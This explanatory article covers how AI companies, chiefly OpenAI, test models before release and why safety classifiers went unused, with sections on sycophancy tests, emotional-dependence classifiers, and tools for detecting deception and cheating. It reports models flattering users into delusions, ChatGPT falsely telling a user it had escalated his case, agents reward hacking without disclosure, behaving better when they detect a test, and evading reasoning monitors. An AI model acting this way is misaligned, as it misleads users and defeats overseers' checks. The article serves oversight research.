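# Unused safety tools at AI companies, and how internal safety teams are resourced and overruled

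## How a model is checked before release

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, test each new model before releasing it to the public. They check what the model can do, how it behaves in conversation, and whether it could harm its users or help them harm others. Much of this work relies on evaluations and classifiers. An evaluation is a repeatable test that scores how a model behaves or what it can do. A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that labels a message or a whole conversation as showing a given trait, such as flattery.

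A safety tool protects people only if someone runs it on the model being released and the result reaches people who are able and willing to act on it. Companies have released models when one of these conditions did not hold. Most public information about these cases concerns OpenAI, but that may be due to press attention and the company's own disclosures as much as its conduct.

### Training after the first phase

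Developers first pre-train a chat model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting base model can plausibly continue almost any passage, but it has no consistent way of answering questions until developers train it further, in a phase called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem on a ChatGPT update that the company had withdrawn a few days earlier, gives a good, plain account of post-training.

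OpenAI begins post-training with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers adjust the base model to produce responses like those in a broad set of ideal examples written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows. The model generates responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This cycle repeats over many prompts.

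The ratings come from reward signals, which are separate measures of what makes a response good. OpenAI's signals include whether the response is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published statement of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, and the weights shape the final model.

An invented example shows how much the reward weights matter. Suppose the reward depends only on correctness and user approval, each scored from 0 to 1, and equals (1 − w) × correctness + w × approval, where w is the weight on approval. A blunt, accurate answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering, less accurate answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. At w = 0.1, the blunt answer gets the higher reward, 0.85 to 0.72. At w = 0.5, the flattering answer does, 0.80 to 0.65. The rewards are equal at about w = 0.29. A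 developer who never wanted flattery can therefore make a model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, by giving user approval more weight.

Post-training continues after a model's first release. In the year after OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, developers typically tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one model. A side effect of the combination may therefore first appear when the finished candidate goes to review.

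### The stages of review

OpenAI said in May 2025 that a candidate model went through offline evaluations, expert spot checks, safety evaluations and a small trial with real users.

In the offline evaluations, staff run the candidate model on fixed datasets, away from live users. The datasets cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. These tests are easy to repeat and to compare across models, but they miss problems that the datasets don't cover.

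Expert spot checks are meant to cover some of that gap. Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend significant time talking to the candidate and judge whether its answers seem helpful and respectful. OpenAI calls these sessions "vibe checks" and admits that they involve taste. But a tester who senses something wrong may be unable to name it or prove it. A writer at the AI newsletter Interconnects observed that models with odd behaviour are common, that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with them, and that relying on qualitative judgement "feels risky". The writer also cited Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which many programmers still considered worse than its predecessor because of its hallucinations and odd habits.

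The safety evaluations check whether the candidate meets the company's minimum standard. In 2025 they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. Two other checks were more demanding and applied only to some candidates. In red teaming, testers inside and outside the company deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A separate assessment examines whether the model could contribute to severe harm such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. OpenAI reserved the severe-harm assessment for models that might be at the frontier of capability, and red teaming for those and for models that brought risky new product features. A routine change to an existing model's personality could be released without either check.

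The severe-harm assessment follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. This is a safety framework, a company's written policy on which risks it tests for and what must happen before release. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose dangerous capabilities reach a "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model at the "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation.

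Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon, so testers use substitute tests. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet Californian and European law, staff decide in advance what score on a set of automated tests may signal a new tier of risk. One such tier covers models that meaningfully help people with only basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a tier, but a high score does not prove that it has. The company then looks at further evidence, such as expert red teaming and outside evaluations, and judges the evidence as a whole. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompting or added software may later reveal greater capabilities.

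The last step is an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their behaviour with that of the others. By then OpenAI has run its safety checks and believes that the candidate may be an improvement. It counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, asks users to choose between two responses side by side, and looks at patterns of use. These measures reflect what users like, so they are poorly suited to detecting a trait that pleases users while harming them. The test is also a small-scale release, since the users in it are members of the public.

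### Evaluations that block and evaluations that track

A blocking evaluation stops a release if the model fails it. Companies run other evaluations only to track a trait. Staff record the score and compare it with earlier models' scores, but a poor result does not by itself delay the launch.

In May 2025 OpenAI put its tests for malicious use among those that could block a launch. It was still extending its evaluations of hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, and had used these "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". This division suggests that OpenAI saw more danger in malicious users than in a model that misled well-meaning ones.

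A hallucination test that can never change the release decision doesn't protect users on launch day, though researchers may learn from it in the longer run. The case for only tracking hallucination is that every language model hallucinates to some degree, so any pass mark is partly arbitrary, and a crude test that can block a release may delay a model that is better than the one it would replace. OpenAI came to favor blocking, and promised in the same post-mortem to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for it, even when it had only rough measurements or testers' impressions.

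OpenAI concluded in 2026 that a new model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI treats harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to sway an election, differently from severe risks like this one. In its governance framework, it says that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than evaluations before release. Under that approach, a pre-release test would seldom block a model because of manipulation risk.

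The effect of the 2025 promise on practice is harder to establish. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives results for hallucination, deception and emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI also introduced new evaluations of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend, which the model must pass before staff may use it widely inside the company. But readers cannot tell from a published score for emotional reliance what score would have stopped the launch. When OpenAI opened a public web page of safety results, it described them as "one part of our decision-making", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

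### The teams involved

Several kinds of team have a hand in these checks, and at OpenAI their names and reporting lines change often.

A model behaviour team shapes the personality of the model. OpenAI's team had about 14 researchers in August 2025, when the company merged it into its larger post-training group, TechBriefly (2025) reported, citing a staff memo seen by the news site TechCrunch. The teams that succeeded it still work closely with training. In a job notice for a team working on the personality of its agents, OpenAI asks researchers to turn their insights into evaluations, training data and reward signals. This arrangement lets researchers apply their judgements about character to the model quickly, but the people who help build the model's manner may also be the ones who test it.

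OpenAI calls its main applied safety group "safety systems". According to The Next Web, a technology news site, Johannes Heidecke led the group from 2024 until he left in July 2026, and his work covered alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities. When he left, OpenAI was merging its safety organisation into research, and the executive who wrote to employees about the change said safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in launch decisions.

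OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to contain them, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Alignment researchers study why models act against their developers' intentions and build methods to detect when they do. On its alignment blog, OpenAI described one such method, which uses reasoning models to read real conversations for subtle signs that a response had failed the user, including signs the user had not noticed. The method is for failures that appear only across the full range of real use, so it works after release and cannot replace testing beforehand.

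Product policy staff write the rules on what a product may do. Brian Fuller, who works on product policy at OpenAI, discussed the job and the balance it requires between innovation and ethical responsibility on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare (Frazier and Fuller, 2025).

### Four ways a tool can fail to protect users

With this many stages and teams, a warning can get lost at several points.

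- Nobody built the tool. Staff who used a long-running model inside OpenAI saw failures that its existing pre-release evaluations had not captured, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).
- The company built the tool but left it outside the process. OpenAI monitored its models for misbehaviour during development, but not in every training run and every other use that involved software tools, as it admitted in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
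- Staff ran the tool, but its result could not block a launch. OpenAI's evaluations for hallucination and deception were mostly in this position in May 2025.
- A tool or a tester raised a warning, and the people in charge set it aside. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

A missing tool differs from the other failures on the list because the company had nothing to leave unused. It is included because "We had no test for that" is a natural explanation after something goes wrong, and how convincing it is depends on whether a suitable test was already available, perhaps free from outside researchers. When managers set aside a warning, a fair judgement of their decision depends on how the warning looked at the time. Such warnings seem obvious in hindsight, but testers presumably voice doubts about many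 models that turn out well.

### How far to trust the evidence

Outsiders learn about these failures from sources that vary in reliability. The most reliable is a company's admission against its own interest. When OpenAI wrote that its monitoring had gaps, it had access to the records and no obvious motive to invent the fault. The same company is less credible when it explains its motives or promises reform, because it chooses what to disclose.

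The next kind of source is a former employee who speaks under their own name. Steven Adler, the guest on the *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier and Adler, 2025), led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, so listeners can work out which events he could have seen. A named witness also risks their reputation. But former staff may have left before the events in question, or on bad terms.

Anonymous staff quoted by reporters rank lower as evidence because readers, unlike the reporter, don't know who they are and can't compare their accounts. Press reports can also be disputed over the choice of a word. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. The Next Web repeated the story, then added OpenAI's flat denial and conceded that it should have asked the company for comment before publishing. OpenAI did not dispute that senior staff in existing teams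 were now in charge of biological and cyber risks, but it denied that this amounted to disbanding the team. The Next Web's article does not corroborate the Financial Times report because it was based on that report.

An allegation in a lawsuit is the weakest of the four on its own, because lawyers write complaints to win and no court has yet tested the claims. Internal documents and sworn testimony that come out later in the case can be much stronger, sometimes as strong as an admission.

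## Tools that detect flattery, dependence and the reinforcement of delusions

Researchers could test language models for sycophancy well before flattery by chatbots became a public problem. Anthropic developed such an evaluation in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries noted in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation. In March 2025 OpenAI published classifiers that look for emotional attachment in conversations, so it had relevant tools that spring, when ChatGPT was telling some users that their delusions were true. But these tools make mistakes, and they suit some jobs much better than others.

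### Tests for sycophancy

A simple sycophancy evaluation asks a model the same question twice and changes only the description of the user. In an invented example, a retired teacher who believes that governments should tax the rich more heavily asks whether higher taxes on the rich would help the economy, and the model must answer yes or no. In the second prompt, a business owner who believes that taxes are already too high asks the same question. A model that ignores the users' opinions gives the same answer both times, so it agrees with exactly one of them. A sycophantic model answers yes to the teacher and no to the business owner. The score is the share of answers, over many such pairs, that match the user's opinion. It ranges from 50% for a model that ignores those opinions to 100% for one that always follows them.

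Anthropic's 2022 work on model-written evaluations tested for sycophancy with questions that included a biography of the user. Language models wrote the biographies, so the researchers could produce thousands of questions cheaply. Larger models were more likely to repeat the user's opinion back. A 2023 follow-up by Anthropic researchers examined free-form answers and found that AI assistants often gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it. It also found that people comparing two responses sometimes preferred a well-written flattering one to a correct one, which helps explain how training on user approval can produce sycophancy.

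Such short tests reveal little about conversations that go on for days, which is how most of the reported delusions developed. Spiral-Bench, a public test by the independent researcher Sam Paech, comes closer to such conversations. One language model plays a user, and the model under test replies for 20 turns. The test has 30 opening prompts, on subjects such as mania, conspiracies and AI consciousness. A third model grades every reply on nine criteria, including sycophancy, reinforcement of delusions, pushback and referral to outside help.

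*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) adapted Spiral-Bench to test whether such benchmarks measure the product people use. Most researchers test models through an API, the connection that software developers use, because it is cheap and easy to automate, but ChatGPT's website may add instructions and filters. The study ran 14 opening prompts on GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the website, producing 56 conversations. Two research assistants graded every reply.

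GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the website, and it referred users to help far less often. GPT-5 behaved worse on the website, but the gap was smaller. The same API model also behaved quite differently when the team tested it again two months later. A company may therefore get misleading results if it tests a model without the finished product's instructions and filters, and results can go out of date quickly.

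Grading is also uncertain. The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across individual behaviors, though the main findings held whichever grader the team used. The choice of simulated user also matters. A tester whose notes appear in *AI Craziness Notes*, a post by the blogger thezvi, found that messages taken from Spiral-Bench drew wild replies from Claude on its public website, while the tester's own messages did not.

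Companies choose their own tests. OpenAI was still working on sycophancy evaluations in April 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Its standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and that October it added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis, to the tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). These categories do not cover general flattery of a healthy user, such as praise for a bad business plan.

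### EmoClassifiers

OpenAI's first published tools for detecting emotional dependence came out of a research project with the MIT Media Lab. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) examined how often people used ChatGPT for emotional purposes and whether heavy use was associated with loneliness or dependence. Because nobody could read millions of private conversations, the researchers built EmoClassifiersV1, a set of 25 automatic classifiers. Each is a written question that a language model answers about a conversation.

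The classifiers work in two stages. Five broad ones first check the whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and potential dependence. The other 20 are narrower. Twelve check the user's messages (for example, whether the user prefers the chatbot to people), six check the assistant's messages (for example, whether it claims to be sentient), and two check an exchange between user and assistant. Each narrow classifier is linked to one or more broad ones and runs only if at least one of those gives a positive result. A request for help with a spreadsheet would normally test negative on all five broad classifiers, so the system would record "no" for the other 20 without running them.

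This design saves a lot of compute. The researchers ran about 36 million classifications on just over 3 million conversations, or roughly 12 per conversation instead of 25.

The classifiers' questions are simple. The "Pet Name" prompt, for example, instructs a language model to decide whether the assistant's message uses a pet name such as "honey" or "sweetie". The model receives a snippet of conversation with the last message marked, and must answer yes, no or unsure about that message alone. In the published illustration, the user calls ChatGPT a best friend and the assistant replies "Neat!" The correct answer is no, because the assistant used no pet name. A different classifier covers the user's affection. The full instructions also tell the model to disregard any fictional story that the user wants help writing. That rule prevents many false alarms, but it could also cause the classifier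 to miss a user who presents a real crisis as fiction.

The 3 million conversations came from users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, in which people speak to the model, and the classifiers worked on transcripts. Most of the heavy users almost never triggered a given classifier. The top tenth of them triggered the classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. About 400 users had answered a survey, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the labels are meaningful. Because the triggers were concentrated among a few users, an average across all users, such as a company might calculate in an A/B test, could easily miss a serious problem.

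The same team ran a controlled trial in which 981 people completed 28 days of daily use. Those who spent the most time reported more emotional dependence and less contact with other people at the end. But participants chose how much extra time to spend, so the trial can't show that the extra use caused the harm.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, analyzed only conversations in English, and warned that results depend on which language model does the classifying. They offered the classifiers as a way to describe patterns across many users and did not expect them to judge individual conversations precisely.

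They also identified a problem with long conversations. In the trial data, one flagged message was enough to flag a whole conversation. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and that its errors are independent of each other. It will then flag about 10% of harmless conversations with 10 messages, but about 87% of those with 200. (For the 3 million conversations outside the trial, the researchers had the model judge each conversation as a whole.)

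Their correction treats every long conversation as if it had a standard length of K messages. If a conversation has N messages and the classifier flags m of them, the adjusted score is the chance that K messages drawn at random would include at least one flagged message:

adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With K = 10, a 200-message conversation with two flagged messages scores about 0.10 instead of 1. A 10-message conversation with two flagged messages still scores 1.

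The team later built a larger set, EmoClassifiersV2, with 53 classifiers and a set of examples for checking each one. OpenAI released the prompts for both sets. According to Ecosyste.ms (2025), an index of open-source software, the public code repository dates from March 17, 2025 and carries the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the code for free. More than five weeks later, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew for sycophancy.

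Outside researchers have since built similar tools without access to a company's data. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) describes a system that screens ongoing conversations for parasocial attachment, a one-sided emotional bond. A general-purpose Claude model judges each user message and each reply several times, with the earlier conversation as context. This was only a feasibility study, but it suggests a company with a capable model already has most of what it needs to build a detector.

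### The Brooks transcript

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT. It convinced him that he had discovered a new form of mathematics and that the fate of the world depended on what he did next. He stopped believing this after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini chatbot. Steven Adler, the former head of dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, later got Brooks's permission to study the transcript of more than a million words.

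In October 2025 Adler published results from running OpenAI's own classifiers on a sample of 200 messages. More than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness, as Landymore reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. EmoClassifiersV1 has no classifier for either trait, so Adler probably used classifiers from the second set.

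These percentages are so high that sampling error hardly matters. But Adler chose the transcript because the conversation had gone badly, and the figures would be more useful alongside the rates for ordinary conversations. ChatGPT may agree with most users most of the time, often because they are right. The test shows that OpenAI's classifiers respond strongly to a severe case, but not how many harmless conversations they would also flag.

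It is not publicly known whether OpenAI was running these classifiers at the time. Adler wrote that the signs were there "if someone at OpenAI had been using the safety tools they built". He was firmer in an interview for *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025), where he said that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Adler had left OpenAI before it published the classifiers, so he seems to have inferred this from what happened to Brooks rather than seen it himself. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved responses to people in distress, but its statement did not mention the classifiers.

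Brooks had also tried to report the problem himself. When he demanded that ChatGPT report its own behavior, it falsely replied that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review. ChatGPT could not request a review, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler, and could not check whether an automatic system had flagged anything. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, described the psychological harm and included excerpts. He got largely generic replies, including advice on changing the name that ChatGPT used for him. A classifier could have found the problem earlier, but even after receiving a clear written complaint from the person affected, support staff didn't pass the case to the team responsible for user safety.

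### Self-harm flags and the Raine lawsuit

In early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

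Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 with a confidence score above 50% and 23 above 90%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. The family's *First Amended Complaint* describes a decline that OpenAI's systems "tracked but never stopped".

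Both accounts can be true, because an automatic classifier may score every message for self-harm while no employee searches the scores or acts on them. If the numbers in the complaint are right, more than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, so the threshold for a flag was low. Staff would then have had good reason to ignore many of the flags. Ignoring 23 messages from a single user that scored above 90% is harder to justify.

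The complaint also argues that OpenAI had technology that could have stopped dangerous conversations or sent messages for human review, and that it already used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. On this account, OpenAI could detect signs of self-harm and could intervene, but chose not to make detection trigger intervention.

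OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). These points concern the cause of his death, not what OpenAI did with the flags, which its internal records could show. OpenAI has conceded a more limited fault, that its safeguards sometimes fail because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing", as quoted in Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people*, a news digest.

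### What OpenAI has added since

Psychiatric Times (2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI was still promising to develop tools to "better detect signs of mental or emotional distress". By late November, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company was searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and could alert parents if a child indicated a plan for self-harm. ChatGPT also began to suggest breaks during long sessions and to pass sensitive conversations to safer models.

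OpenAI made its main change to the model itself in an update to GPT-5, which it described in October. The company wrote detailed guides to three kinds of sensitive conversation, describing good and bad responses, and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. It used the guides to train the model, estimate how common such conversations were, and grade responses in more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations of each kind.

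| Type of conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Acceptable test responses, earlier GPT-5 | Acceptable test responses, updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 97% |

The test scores rose a great deal, but OpenAI trained the model on guides it had written and then graded it against the same guides, so some of the gain may come from the model learning the test. Clinicians who compared responses directly found a smaller improvement, though against a different baseline. They judged that the updated model gave 39% fewer undesirable responses than GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental health symptoms. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits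 how accurate any automatic grader can be.

In independent tests on ChatGPT's website, Kirgis and colleagues found about three times as much harmful behavior per turn from GPT-4o as from GPT-5, although GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

The estimates of how many users are affected are harder to check. Three former US consumer-protection officials, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), objected that OpenAI had not explained why it chose these categories or described in detail how it identified problem conversations. OpenAI had also warned that future figures might not be comparable, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether the problem is shrinking. Adler, quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, has said that companies tend to publish what reflects well on them. According to the Pulitzer Center, OpenAI has since said that the estimates "come with uncertainty".

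The Pulitzer Center also reported a 2026 lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini drew a Florida man into a delusional world before his suicide. Much less is public about how Google detects such conversations, so it's hard to say whether OpenAI was unusually slow.

### Finding users in distress and comparing models

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when its target is rare. OpenAI makes this point with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Its estimate for psychosis and mania shows how large this problem is.

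Suppose a classifier correctly flags 95% of users who show signs of such an emergency and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (both rates are invented). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.07% of them is 560,000 people.

- The classifier flags 532,000 of the 560,000 true cases and misses 28,000.
- It also flags 1% of the other 799,440,000 users, or about 7,994,000 people.
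- In total it flags about 8.5 million people, of whom only about 6% are true cases.

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flagged user, OpenAI would need almost 18,000 full-time reviewers. If it instead set a stricter threshold, so that the classifier wrongly flagged only one user in 10,000, there would be about 80,000 false alarms. If the classifier still caught 60% of true cases, about four in five flags would be correct, but it would miss 224,000 people. The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag, because an unnecessary call to the police could do much more harm than an unnecessary suggestion to take a break.

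Long conversations can make detection easier. One flagged message is weak evidence, but Brooks's transcript contained a great many. A company could have staff review only users whose conversations trigger several classifiers day after day. Errors in one conversation are often related, because a misunderstood joke or role-play can trigger a classifier repeatedly, so the company would still have to measure how often this method fails.

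A comparison between two models before release is a much easier problem. Suppose developers run two candidates on 10,000 test conversations each. Candidate A reinforces a delusion in 2% of them and candidate B in 5%. With the original error rates, the classifier gives these results:

- For A, it flags 190 of the 200 bad conversations and 98 of the 9,800 harmless ones, a total of 288.
- For B, it flags 475 of the 500 bad conversations and 95 of the 9,500 harmless ones, a total of 570.

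About a third of A's flags are false, but the two models have nearly the same number of false alarms, so these almost cancel out in the comparison. The difference of 282 flags is roughly ten times what chance would normally produce. Developers can therefore see that B is worse without knowing which individual flags are correct, even if the tool is poor at singling out users.

Phang and colleagues ran a trial in which some participants used a voice assistant instructed to be engaging and others used one instructed to be neutral and professional. The classifiers for assistant messages flagged the engaging version's messages more often, so they detected the difference in personality that the researchers had created.

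Comparing models this way is reliable only if the classifier has similar error rates for both. Suppose candidate A has a warmer style, and the classifier mistakes this warmth for reinforcement in 4% of harmless conversations instead of 1%. It would then flag A 582 times, slightly more than B, although A is still the safer model. Developers can check for this by having people read a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations from each candidate. With a few hundred flags per model, a small team could do this in days.

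## Tools that detect deception, cheating and unauthorised actions

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools such as a browser or a command line. It can produce a perfect result by cheating, so developers need to know how it worked as well as what it produced. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means earning a good score without doing the task as its designers intended. It is very common. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not disclose it when asked.

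A developer can look for deception, cheating and unauthorised actions by testing a model in simulated situations, reading the reasoning it writes while it works, or examining the patterns of numbers inside it.

### Audits by another model

Anthropic released Petri, a free, open-source tool for automated audits, in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation to explore. For example, the model under test might work as an office assistant and discover that its employer is hiding a product fault. An auditor model plays the people involved and makes up the results of any software tools, while the tested model responds over many turns. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. The researcher gets both the scores and the transcripts, and Anthropic says the process takes only minutes of hands-on effort per question.

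In Petri's first published trial, 14 models went through 111 scenarios each. Holguin (2025), in *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source AI safety audit tool*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had the lowest rates of problematic behaviour, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 were more deceptive. Anthropic called the results preliminary. Open Source For You's *Anthropic Launches Petri Tool To Automate AI Safety Audits* notes that judge models may be biased, which matters because one of Anthropic's own models scored near the top of a test Anthropic had designed.

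Audits also miss things. In July 2025 Anthropic tested an earlier auditing agent on models in which researchers had planted ten odd behaviours, and the agent found seven. The researchers could count the misses only because they knew what they had planted, and nobody has a list of a new model's odd behaviours.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better because of it. According to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the second version of Petri, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and made the simulations more realistic, partly to reduce this effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected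 the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice called it very tentative. But if the result holds more widely, a good audit score is weaker evidence of good behaviour for a recent model than it was for an older one.

Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a chess program in all 20 attempts at a test of "your ability to play chess", and never disclosed it. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own thinking. Astra used the program in none of five further attempts. It may have misunderstood the original rule, although that doesn't explain why it didn't disclose using the program.

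### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, usually another language model, receives this reasoning along with the task and a record of the model's actions. It returns a flag or a severity score, often with an explanation. The method works because the reasoning is often surprisingly explicit about the model's plans.

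In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (March 2025), OpenAI researchers measured how much more cheating a monitor catches when it can read a model's reasoning. The model they used had learned during training to cheat at programming tasks by making the tests pass without writing working code. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%.

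The main known error is that a model may leave things out of its reasoning. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic slipped hints about the correct answers into questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the model relied on a hint, it mentioned this in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Reasoning that looks innocent is therefore weak evidence that the model behaved well. OpenAI's researchers also warned developers against penalising suspicious reasoning during training, because the reasoning then became less informative while some of the cheating continued. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors of this kind in some tests, as quoted in Mowshowitz's review of the model's system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

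It is hard to measure exactly how often a monitor errs, because researchers need transcripts whose true contents they know. The evaluation group METR (2025) published a large labelled collection for this purpose. It contains 103 cases in which agents tried to bypass a task's limits unprompted, and smaller numbers of other unprompted behaviours, such as giving up early. It also contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without reading them. METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong, which is nearly 500 runs, several times the number of confirmed unprompted cheats. If a monitor correctly flagged one of these mislabelled runs, the flag would appear to be a false alarm.

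The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, had a similar difficulty when it built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its past tests for cheating. According to NIST, the agency that houses the centre, staff checked every case of successful cheating they reported but cautioned that the tool could have missed others. To find those, staff would have to read all the transcripts the tool did not flag.

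### Patterns inside the model

As a language model processes text, it turns each piece into long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that accompany a given behaviour. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which takes the activations h from one layer of the model and computes

score = w · h + b

Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to examples they have labelled honest or deceptive. The probe then flags any response whose average score is above a chosen threshold. Unlike a monitor that reads reasoning, the probe outputs only a number, without an explanation.

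Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI models, tested such a probe on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The test cases included a simulated trader who concealed insider dealing. With the threshold set so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. Apollo still judged it too weak to serve as a robust defence, partly because a probe can respond to text about deception when nobody is deceiving anyone.

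Another problem is rarity, which also affects the detection of users in distress. If, hypothetically, one response in 10,000 were deceptive, fewer than 1% of the probe's flags would be correct.

Interpretability may be more useful for checking the other tools. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it found internal patterns associated with the model recognising that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these patterns and reran some of the tests, the model misbehaved more. This gave them a rough idea of how much this recognition had improved the model's scores, which an ordinary audit can't provide.

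These methods require access to the model's internal numbers, which normally only the developer has for a closed model such as GPT-6 or Claude. If the developer doesn't run a probe on such a model, probably nobody will. Outsiders can, however, run Petri on almost any model they can send messages to.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards turned off, and both published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, using an early version of Petri for part of the work. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

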